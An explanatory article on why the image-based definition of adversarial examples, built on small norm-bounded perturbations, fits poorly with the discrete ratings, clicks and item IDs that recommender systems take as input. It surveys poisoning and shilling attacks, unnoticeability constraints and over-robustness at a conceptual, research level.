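# Adversarial examples for recommender systems: discrete inputs and the unnoticeability constraint

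## What is an adversarial example, and what does a recommender system take as input?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Its best-known topic is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, usually by very little, so that a trained model gives a wrong output for it. In the usual illustration, an image classifier (a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories) correctly labels a photograph of a panda "panda", but labels it "gibbon" after a change to the pixels that a viewer does not notice.

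Recommender systems choose which films, products or songs a service shows each user. They learn from data, and some people have a motive to interfere with them because a product that appears in more lists tends to sell more. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020), in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, reviewed 74 articles that apply adversarial methods to recommendation, and traced the interest in such attacks back to the first results on images. The recommender literature adopted the term "adversarial example" and its definition from work on images, although nobody can change a click by an amount too small to see. Choosing a better definition requires knowing what the original requires of an image and what a recommender system takes as input instead.

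### The definition for images

To a computer, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They scaled the numbers to lie between 0 and 1. For an image x and a wrong label l, they posed the problem of finding the smallest change r, called a perturbation, such that the classifier gives the label l to x + r. Every number in x + r must still lie between 0 and 1, so that x + r is still a picture. They measured the size of r by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

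An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimisation method. For every network they studied, they found a misclassified image close to each image they tried. One network was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into categories. On 64 randomly chosen photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AlexNet classified all the altered pictures they displayed as "ostrich". The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

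Later work mostly turns the problem round, by fixing the permitted size in advance and looking for the worst change within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and δ for the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. For images S is normally a norm ball, which contains every perturbation whose norm is at most some chosen ε (epsilon). The choice of norm decides what "small" means:

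- L2 limits the overall length of the change.
- L∞ limits the largest change to any single number, so that every number may move but none may move by more than ε.
- L0 limits how many numbers change, and puts no limit on how far each of them moves.

Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture similarity as people perceive it. They chose the L∞ ball as a convenient approximation and named better notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future research.

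The simplest way to attack inside an L∞ ball is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put in one formula:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is again the loss and η the perturbation. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each number in the picture, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. Every number therefore moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss, and one gradient calculation finds all the directions.

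Goodfellow and colleagues explained the success of such tiny steps with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average magnitude m, the output changes by ε · m · n. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. With n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the output shifts by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Mądry and colleagues interpreted the method as a single step towards solving their maximisation problem. Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that repeats smaller steps and moves the picture back into the ball whenever it leaves.

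Researchers usually state ε as a fraction of 255 because digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The customary budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses 8/255 by default, and *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of classifiers trained to resist attack, applies 8/255 to CIFAR-10 and 4/255 to ImageNet. The classifiers in *VanillaBench* correctly labelled 82–94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 27–64% of attacked ones.

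### The two assumptions behind the definition

The definition assumes that a person sees no difference between x and x + δ, and that the correct label therefore stays the same. The classifier's new answer counts as an error because of this second assumption. A benchmark scores the altered picture against the original's label, without anyone checking the altered picture again. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) similarly describes the original and altered inputs as seemingly identical to the human eye.

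Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small changes without relying on an experiment. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change below that precision. This argument doesn't apply to a change of 8/255, which is eight times as large. Their own experiments on handwritten digits used a much larger ε of 0.25. They justified this by arguing that the pixels are close to binary ("ink" or "no ink") and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. A shift of a quarter of the range is plainly visible, so the first assumption no longer held and the definition rested on the second alone.

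Two groups have since tested the assumptions at the customary budget. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether they could tell an altered picture from an unaltered one. Each participant judged ten bird photographs in five versions: the original and perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants nearly always missed the smallest change, noticed changes of 4/255 and above more often than not, and noticed the 8/255 change over 80% of the time. The researchers had shown them a heavily altered sample beforehand, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. The photographs were also much larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, so the 80% figure may not apply to those.

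Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, instead checked whether attacked pictures still matched their original labels. They attacked their best CIFAR-10 model, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that the model got wrong. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 then classified these pictures. The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the humans gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human judges saw the same wrong object as the model, so the attack had effectively turned the picture into one of something else. If people would have classified all the remaining test pictures correctly, their average accuracy under attack would be about 90%.

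This is a small study, and its judges came from the team that ran it. The model may also have made the problem worse. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a network that had been hardened against attack, and they cite earlier findings that attacks on such networks produce pictures that fool people more easily. Despite these reservations, both assumptions seem to hold only approximately at the budget most papers use, even in the domain for which researchers devised them.

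The first assumption may also not apply to real attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes a search for a real product or service that an attacker could attack only with an indistinguishable change, and the search found no compelling case. A less noticeable change often helps because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone reacts, but an attacker who cannot manage one will use a cruder change. Someone who uses false data to promote a product in an online shop is in a similar position. It helps if the shop does not detect and remove the data, but no customer compares the data with an original.

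### What a recommender system has instead of a picture

Most of the systems in this literature use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the behaviour of other users. It assumes that people who agreed in the past will continue to agree. The input is the interaction matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. With explicit feedback, the cells hold ratings that users gave on purpose, such as one to five stars. With implicit feedback, a cell holds a 1 if the service has logged a click, a viewing or a purchase. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *BPR* that most feedback in practice is implicit, because the service collects it automatically, and that an empty cell is ambiguous, since the user may dislike the item or may not have come across it yet.

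Here is a small implicit matrix with four users and five films. Each user's row is their profile. The numbers below the matrix are invented examples of what a trained model might contain.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Item embedding* | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 1.0) | (0.0, 0.9) |
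| *Ana's predicted score* | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

An embedding is a short list of numbers that the model learns for each user and each item. Matrix factorisation, the classic method, looks for embeddings whose products approximate the whole matrix. The predicted score of user u for item i is the dot product wᵤ · hᵢ, calculated by multiplying the two embeddings position by position and adding the results. Suppose Ana's embedding is (0.9, 0.1) and film C's is (0.8, 0.2). Her predicted score for C is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. C scores highest of the three films she has not seen, so the system recommends it. The recommendation probably comes from Ben's viewing, since he watched the same two films as Ana and also film C.

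Rendle and colleagues observed that if a model learned its embeddings by fitting the ones and zeros directly, and was flexible enough to fit the table exactly, it would predict 0 for every film that Ana has not seen and so could not rank those films. Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), trains on pairs of items, one that the user has interacted with and one that she has not, and adjusts the embeddings so that the first scores higher. For Ana and the films A and D, the difference in scores is 0.91 − 0.19 = 0.72, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−0.72) turns into a probability of 0.67 that she prefers A. Training raises these probabilities across all the pairs by minimising the pairwise ranking loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, with a penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large.

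Other systems keep the order of events. Ana's profile is then a sequence of item IDs, (B, A) if she watched film B before film A, and the model predicts the next item.

Once trained, a plain matrix factorisation model takes only a user number and an item number as input and looks up their embeddings. Ana's embedding already reflects her history, and later changes to that history have no effect until the service retrains the model or recomputes her embedding. A sequence model takes the history as input each time it makes a recommendation, so an extra item can change the next list.

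### Where an attacker can intervene

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems. Privacy attacks, which concern what an outsider can find out, are not discussed here.

An evasion attack changes the input of a model that has already been trained. For example, if an intruder plays one extra song from Ana's account on a music service that uses a sequence model, her next list may change, but the model's parameters stay the same. Altering the panda image is also an evasion attack. A poisoning attack changes the data that a service will use to train its model. Suppose a shop retrains its model every night on the day's clicks, and someone adds false clicks on a kettle during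 the day. By the next morning the kettle's embedding has changed, and the shop may recommend it to customers whose own records nobody altered.

Attacks also differ in whose profile the attacker uses. Profile pollution changes a real user's history, for instance through a malicious web page that makes a visitor's browser send clicks to a video service where she is logged in. Profile injection, also called shilling, adds fake users with made-up histories. For example, a publisher might open fifty accounts and have each one give five stars to several popular books and to the publisher's own.

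Pollution and injection can each be evasion or poisoning. Pollution is evasion when the model takes the history directly as input, and it also becomes poisoning if the next training run includes the false clicks. Injection is nearly always poisoning. The exception is a system that compares Ana's row with other users' rows when it makes recommendations, because an invented row can then take effect without retraining. The distinction between pollution and injection probably matters more for defining "small", because we can count the differences between a polluted profile and its original, whereas an invented profile has no original and can only be compared with genuine users in general.

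Researchers commonly measure how well an attack promotes an item by the hit ratio, or HR@K, which is the share of users whose top K recommendations contain that item. If a book is in the top ten for 12 of 1,000 users before an attack and 87 afterwards, HR@10 rises from 1.2% to 8.7%. The count should include only real users, since the attacker's fake accounts would inflate it, and it usually excludes users who already own the book. HR@K is also the name of an accuracy measure, where the item is the one each user actually chose next, which researchers held back from training. In that case, a high value is good for the service.

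## Why can a change to ratings or clicks not be made too small to see?

The definition for images relies on four properties that ratings and clicks lack. A pixel value can change by a tiny amount, pictures with similar pixel values usually look similar, a person can judge the result by eye, and a classifier labels each picture separately. Each missing property causes a different problem, so a definition that fixes one may not fix the others.

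### Ratings and clicks have no small steps

Services collect ratings on a coarse scale. With one to five stars, the smallest possible change is one star, or a quarter of the range. That is about eight times the customary limit of 8/255 for a pixel. Under the pixel limit, an attacker could raise a rating of 4 to at most 4.13, which a service that accepts only whole stars cannot record. Half stars reduce the smallest change to 11% of the range on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

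Clicks are even coarser than ratings, because a cell can only change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and either change covers the whole range.

Some services log finer signals, such as how many seconds a person watched or how often she played a song, and in principle an attacker could change those slightly. But researchers often discard this detail before they start. In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) followed earlier work and turned every one-to-five film rating in MovieLens 1M, and every listening record in an extract from Last.fm, into a 1. A film somebody hated and a film she loved became the same entry. They also say that most recommender research adds small noise to the model's parameters instead because ratings and clicks are discrete.

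Goodfellow and colleagues explained attacks on images as many tiny changes that add up to a large shift in the output, about 10.5 in the earlier example. Ratings and clicks can't be changed by tiny amounts, so this mechanism is also unavailable. A MovieLens click profile has 3,706 cells. With the same average weight of 0.01, one changed click shifts the output by about 0.01, so a shift of 10.5 would take around 1,050 changed clicks, more than a quarter of all the cells. A real attacker would need fewer by choosing the cells with the largest weights, but the effect would still have to come from a few full-sized changes.

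### For clicks, every norm reduces to a count

The usual norms behave oddly on such data, as a small example shows. Suppose a person has rated four of six films, and a second record of the same person's viewing contains only clicks. The table shows three edits to each record and the size of each edit under four norms. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
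|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings, original** | 5 | 4 | – | 2 | – | 3 | | | | |
| B loses one star | 5 | 3 | – | 2 | – | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four ratings move by one star | 4 | 3 | – | 3 | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| D rises from two stars to five | 5 | 4 | – | 5 | – | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Clicks, original** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | | | | |
| C added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
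| B removed, C and E added | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every entry reversed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2.45 | 1 |

The L2 and L0 norms rank the two rating edits differently. Changing all four ratings has an L2 size of 2, and the single large edit to film D has an L2 size of 3, but their L0 sizes are 4 and 1. The smallest L∞ ball that contains anything besides the original profile has a radius of one star. If the person keeps the same four rated films, this ball contains 54 of the 625 possible profiles, including the one in which all four ratings changed. The person originally ranked the films A, B, F, D from best to worst. After the edit, A ties with F, B ties with D, and F ranks above B. Each rating changed by the smallest step the scale allows, but the edit rearranged most of what the profile showed about the person's taste.

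Empty cells in the rating matrix add a further problem. They are commonly stored as 0, so the L2 distance from "not rated" is 1 for a one-star rating and 5 for a five-star rating, although each takes the person one action. An attacker who adds a one-star rating therefore makes a smaller measured change than one who adds a five-star rating, even though the convention has nothing to do with how noticeable either rating would be.

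The click data is simpler, and worse. Each cell that changes does so by exactly 1 in one direction or the other. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a study of the phenomenon in general, gives the formula for the Lp norm of a perturbation δ with n entries:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

If k binary cells change, each one adds 1 to the sum in the Lp norm, whatever the value of p, and the unchanged cells add 0. So L0 and L1 both equal k, and L2 equals the square root of k. L0, L1 and the square of L2 are therefore all equal to the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two vectors differ. L∞ equals 1 if any cell changes.

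An L∞ ball with a radius below 1 thus contains only the original profile. With a radius of 1 it contains every possible profile, including the one in the last row of the table, which has nothing in common with the original. There are 64 possible profiles for six films, and for the 3,706 films of MovieLens the number has 1,116 digits. No radius gives a set between these extremes, so the L∞ norm, which researchers use most for pictures, is useless here.

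The other norms give usable sets, but only by limiting the number of changes. An L2 radius of 2 permits up to four changed clicks, and a radius of 1.9 permits three. A MovieLens profile has 3,706 others one change away and nearly 6.9 million two changes away. A researcher can choose how many changes to allow but cannot make a single change smaller. Very different edits can also have the same size, since adding the year's most popular film to someone's history and adding a film that only three people have ever watched each count as one change.

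### Items have no neighbours

Sequence models take item IDs as input, and these IDs are numbers used only as labels. Film 1,042 may be a thriller and film 1,043 a cartoon, and film 1,042.03 does not exist. Deldjoo and colleagues similarly note that adding a perturbation δ to a user's ID can produce the ID of another user.

Recommender models normally represent each user and item by a one-hot vector instead of calculating with the ID itself, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Directional Adversarial Training for Recommender Systems*. The vector has one position for every user or item, with a 1 in the position for the one it represents and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the vector by the table of embeddings selects the embedding for that user or item. Xu, Chen and colleagues call it irrational to add noise to such an input because the noise changes what the input means.

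The one-hot vectors of any two different items differ in exactly two positions, so the distance between them is always 2 in L0 and L1, about 1.41 in L2 and 1 in L∞. A film is as far from its sequel as from an unrelated documentary. In MovieLens, each film is equally far from all 3,705 others. An attacker can write down a vector with 0.98 in one position and 0.02 in another, and multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives a blend of two embeddings. But no customer action produces such a vector, and a service that looks up embeddings by ID never receives one.

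Text is also discrete, but replacing a word with a synonym often keeps the meaning, which partly solves the problem. Items have no agreed synonyms, so someone could replace a film with another of the same genre, one that the same people tend to watch, or one with a nearby embedding, and these would often be three different films. Which replacement a user would accept as harmless depends on why she watched the original, which the data does not record.

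The model's own embeddings supply a distance that could be used to measure similarity, but this is partly circular because the model under test would determine which changes count as small. Those distances may also not be very stable. Xu and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours of one user, number 16, before and after adding the kind of embedding noise that raises the training loss fastest, and only four of the original ten remained. They picked this user to motivate a gentler method of their own, so the example shows that the problem can occur but is weak evidence of how common it is.

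### Nobody compares a profile with its original

A change can be called imperceptible only in relation to someone who might notice it. For a picture, that is a viewer, and researchers can test with volunteers whether people see the change. A row of the MovieLens matrix is a list of 3,706 cells, of which about 166 are filled on average. Running the service doesn't normally involve a person reading that list, let alone comparing it with an earlier version.

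A few people and programs might still notice something. A user who opens her viewing history may spot a film she has never heard of, but she is much less likely to notice that one is missing. Employees who investigate fraud may read the profiles of suspicious accounts, and many services run software that looks for such accounts automatically. All of these check whether a profile looks odd, whereas the definition for images concerns whether a picture looks different from a particular original.

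Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separated these requirements in a list of what an attacker might have to achieve. In the strictest case, the attacker is given a starting input and must change it in a way no human can detect. In a looser case, the attacker may build any input that looks real to a human. In another, the input must carry some content or "payload" but is otherwise unrestricted. Malware is their example of a case where human perception may play no part, because the program only has to keep working and evade the software that scans for it. They also reproduce an advertising image that a spammer made from scratch to avoid a filter, and remark that the idea of a starting point does not apply to it.

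Most attacks on recommender systems are much more like spam than like the altered panda image. In a fake profile, the payload is normally an interaction with the item the attacker wants to promote, and the rest of the profile only has to avoid attracting attention. Editing a real user's history is closer to the image case, but only that user has any memory of the original history.

When no one views the data, the reason for limiting the number of changes is less clear. Gilmer and colleagues criticise two papers on malware detection that let the attacker change only a few features of a randomly chosen malicious program. They think real malware authors, who have many ways to rewrite their code, would hardly accept this limit. They are less critical of an older paper on spam that also limits the number of changes, because it gives a realistic reason for doing so. A limit for recommender systems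 needs a realistic reason too. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give a possible one in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, which is that each false interaction takes money or effort. That justifies a budget, but an attack within the budget may still be easy to notice, for example if one account rates a thousand books in a minute.

### One person's data changes other people's recommendations

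Collaborative filtering learns each person's recommendations from everyone's behaviour, so changing one person's data can affect what other people are recommended. An image classifier that mistakes one altered panda for a gibbon, by contrast, still labels every other picture as it did before. In the five-film example of the previous section, the system recommended film C to Ana, probably because Ben had watched it. If somebody deletes Ben's click on film C and the service retrains its model, the data will no longer show anyone watching C, and it will probably fall in Ana's ranking. Her own row is unchanged, so the change to her profile is zero under every norm.

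Deldjoo and colleagues note that this dependence may make a prediction harder to disturb, because it rests on a whole group of users rather than a single input. But an attack on one user may also spread to similar users, which they call a cascade effect. Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2019) observed something similar in *Adversarial Attacks on an oblivious recommender*. When they targeted the user whom the model ranked highest for a given item, the attack also hit other users near the top for that item. According to *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, attackers with detailed knowledge can do very well against systems that compare users with each other, while systems that compare items tend to hold up better.

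The size of an attack usually can't be measured as the difference between the original interaction matrix and the changed one, because attackers usually add rows, and the difference between matrices with different numbers of rows is undefined. Christakopoulou and Banerjee draw the attack as a block of fake users underneath the real ones, and *Spattack* (2025), a paper on systems that train across many users' devices, likewise describes data poisoning as the injection of fake users with fabricated interactions. In these cases, the attacker leaves real users' profiles unchanged.

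Adding empty rows to the original matrix makes the subtraction possible, but the result is hard to interpret. Deldjoo and colleagues describe a shilling attack as adding a small fraction α of the number of real users, each with a limited number of ratings. In MovieLens, an α of 1% gives 60 invented users. If each is as active as the average real user, they add 9,960 interactions, about 1% of the data, so L0 is 9,960. If an attacker instead spreads 9,960 false clicks over the 6,040 real users, fewer than two each, L0 is again 9,960, and so are L1 and the square of L2. The two attacks are the same size under a norm on the whole matrix, but detecting them would take completely different methods, because the first creates 60 new accounts while the second leaves nearly every profile looking as it did.

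The dependence between users also changes how an attacker searches for a good perturbation. With a picture, the attacker can work out which way to move each pixel from one gradient calculation. Christakopoulou and Banerjee list retraining and the missing gradient among the difficulties specific to recommenders, because a fake profile has an effect only after the system has learned from it. They had to estimate the gradient by querying the recommender repeatedly.

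### Norms measure perception poorly for pictures too

The small-norm definition of an unnoticeable change is imperfect even for images. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) concluded that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

Earlier work on images had already shown that a change can be hard to notice without being numerically small. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture hardly alters how it looks but changes nearly every pixel value. In the 32-by-32 pictures that Sharif and colleagues reproduce, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and at least one changed by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues give the simpler example of a picture shifted sideways by one pixel. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out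 that small rotations and shifts still fool classifiers that resist L∞ noise.

To test whether a small norm is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to name what they saw in small pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw pictures altered within a similar limit to fool both the network and people. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

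| Limit on the change | Pictures | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4–5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The limits were generous. The L∞ budget of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 now customary, and Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 limit of 6 themselves because they found no accepted value. They acknowledge that tighter limits might have stopped anyone from fooling people. The L0 result is the most worrying for recommender systems, because changes to clicks can only be limited by their number. A team member edited digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible, and people read nearly all of them as a different digit. About as many pixels had changed in the harmless group. The difference came from which pixels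 the editor chose, and there is no reason to expect a count of changed clicks to be any more informative.

A norm can rate a picture of a different digit as closer to the original than a noisy copy of the same digit. In his lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) showed a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 that were only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing each of the 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 gives an L2 distance of 7, although people can still read the digit. L0 and L1 also ranked the pictures in the wrong order in his example. Gilmer and colleagues add that whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have any reason to look for one, and no norm on the pixels measures either.

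Image researchers still use norms despite this. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for instance, studies attacks under the L1 norm and cites Sharif and colleagues. The choice is defensible because, as Gilmer and colleagues accept, a small enough norm does guarantee an image that nobody can tell from the original. A researcher who finds 8/255 too visible can try 4/255 or 1/255, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants nearly always missed a change of 1/255. But the smallest possible budget for attacking a click profile is one change, so it cannot be reduced in the same way.

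Image researchers can also check how poorly a norm matches human perception. Sharif and colleagues tested several alternatives to norms, including structural similarity, a measure of picture quality that agrees fairly well with human judgment. It gave 0.89 out of 1 for two pictures of different animals, but only 0.36 for a picture and a slightly transformed copy. The researchers could recognise these scores as mistakes because anyone can see what the pictures show, and they recommended that future work include studies with human participants. A similar study is hard to design for ratings. A researcher could show volunteers two lists of films and ask whether they notice a difference, but nobody does that task on a real service. The answers would not show whether an attack would succeed there, or whether the two lists should lead to different recommendations.

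### The meaning of "imperceptible" since 2020

Deldjoo and colleagues set out most of these differences in 2020. After explaining that attacks on images have to be imperceptible, or at least inconspicuous, they asked, "How can we capture these notions for designing attacks in RS?" They called this an open challenge and repeated it among the research directions at the end of the survey, where they noted that modifying a user's profile completely changes the meaning of her behaviour. Most existing work had avoided the question by changing embeddings instead of user profiles. Of the 17 works the survey lists on attacking or defending the accuracy of recommendations, 15 do this and two alter user profiles.

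Four years later, Wang and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on poisoning attacks and 46 on defences. They name three practical constraints on an attacker: knowledge of the system, cost and "invisibility". An attack is invisible in their sense if its false data blends in with genuine data well enough that the service's defences don't flag it, so the constraint no longer depends on human eyesight. An earlier survey from the same year, *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024), covers 45 papers and shares much of its wording with theirs, so the two probably shouldn't count as independent evidence that the field has settled on this definition.

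The new meaning has not fully reached the mathematics. Wang and colleagues write the attacker's task as

D_M = argmax L_attack(D, D_M, Θ*), where Θ* = argmin L_rec(f(D, D_M)).

D is the genuine data, D_M is the malicious data, and Θ* is the set of parameters that the recommender f learns from both. L_rec is the recommender's training loss, and L_attack measures how well the attack works. The attacker chooses the malicious data that will work best after the recommender has trained on it. The corresponding formula for images requires the perturbation to come from a permitted set S, but this formula doesn't restrict D_M. Taken literally, it allows a million invented users who all give one book five stars. Cost and invisibility appear only in the surrounding text, so anyone who uses the formula has to add their own limits.

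Those limits are often counts. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) makes it an explicit objective for the attack to be "as imperceptible as possible", and restricts the attack size, which is the number of invented users, and the profile size, which is the number of items each of them interacts with. *Spattack* uses similar language about the effect on recommendations. It describes attacks that promote a particular item as stealthier than attacks that spoil all recommendations, because the bias they introduce may go unnoticed. An attack could be stealthy in this sense even if any fraud team would recognise its profiles as fake.

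## If a user's history is changed, should the recommendations change too?

The altered panda image still shows a panda, so classifying it as a gibbon is a mistake. A user's history is different because the recommender infers the user's taste from it. If somebody who has watched only crime films starts watching documentaries, a good recommender should offer them documentaries. A change in the recommendations is therefore not an error by itself.

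There is also no proper label to compare the output with. The hidden next item that researchers use to measure accuracy shows only one thing a user wanted, and she might have been equally happy with many others. An altered history is harder still, because no real user had it, so nobody knows what such a user would have chosen next.

### Three ways to arrive at the same history

In the earlier five-film example, Ana had watched films A and B, and the system recommended film C. Suppose that a week later her record also contains D and E, the films that Cleo and Dan watched. An intruder may have played them from her account, or she may have started them by accident or lent the account to her brother. She may also have come to like that kind of film.

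If an intruder played the new films in Ana's history, the service should ignore them, because her taste hasn't changed. It should usually ignore films played by accident too, although a household that shares an account may want recommendations for everyone in it. If her taste has changed, the service should adapt its recommendations to the new films. A model that takes only the history as input receives the same data in all three cases and returns the same list, so it can't be right in all of them.

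The best response depends on how common each case is. Suppose 1,000 accounts show a change like Ana's, and 800 of these users meant it, 150 made a slip and 50 had an intruder. A model that follows the new films is right for 800 users, and one that ignores them is right for the other 200. If most of the changes came from intruders, ignoring the new films would be better, even though the histories and the size of the change would be the same.

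An edit that looks exactly like a genuine change of taste best satisfies the unnoticeability constraint because it is the hardest to detect, but a good recommender should also follow it. If an intruder makes such an edit and the recommendations change, the model has arguably made no mistake. Like a classifier that correctly labels a forged photograph, it has produced an output that fits a false input.

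Researchers who edit a user's history and then report a fall in accuracy in effect assume that an intruder made the edits. They keep the user's real next choice as the correct answer, which is reasonable if her taste stayed the same while her record changed, but would be a poor test of how a model should respond to changes in general. Allowing only swaps between similar items, as a stand-in for unchanged taste, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

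### A model can be too robust

Researchers who study graphs have stated this problem more clearly. A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, and a common task is to predict a node's class, such as the subject of a scientific article, from its own features and its neighbours. An interaction matrix is also a graph, with users and items as nodes and clicks as edges. Attacks on graphs add or remove edges, and researchers usually limit the number of changed edges, just as they limit the number of changed clicks.

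Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, asked whether such limits keep the correct class unchanged. They compared the model under test with a reference classifier that stands for the truth. Both of their definitions require the two to agree on the graph before it is altered, so that the model starts from a correct answer.

- G′ is an adversarial example if g gives the same class as before and f gives a different one.
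- G′ is an over-robust example if g gives a different class and f still gives the old one.

Gosch and colleagues needed a setting in which they knew g, so they generated random graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of sharing an edge if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were not, so a typical node had about three neighbours from its own class and fewer than one from the other. Because they had set the rules, they could calculate the most likely class of any node, which they used as g.

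In such a graph, a few edges are strong evidence of a node's class. Each edge multiplies the odds that the two nodes it joins share a class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. If a node has three neighbours from one class and one from the other, and we ignore its features, the odds are about 4.2², or 18 to 1, that it belongs to the first class. After an attacker adds three edges to nodes of the other class, the odds are about 4 to 1 against, so a model that changes its answer is correct.

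The table shows the share of nodes whose most likely class changed after edges to nodes of the other class were added. A node's degree is the number of edges it had originally.

| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges | Degree + 2 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% from features alone, 92% with edges | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 83% from features alone, 95% with edges | 4.4% | 14.1% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
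| 99% from features alone, nearly 100% with edges | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

Where a node's true class depends on its edges, even small budgets include many changes that alter that class. The usual benchmark counts a model as robust if its prediction stays the same throughout, so it rewards the model for being wrong after the true class changes. Gosch and colleagues calculated how much of the measured robustness lay beyond that point. For a graph convolutional network, a standard model that combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, the share in one setting was 30% under a deliberately weak attack and 11% under a stronger attack, Nettack. When they also used the known classes of neighbouring nodes in the prediction, the 30% fell to 21% with no loss of accuracy.

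The extreme case is a classifier that gives every node the same class. It has no adversarial examples because its answer never changes. The equivalent recommender shows everyone the same list of bestsellers. No edit to Ana's history can change her recommendations, but the service is useless to her as a personal guide.

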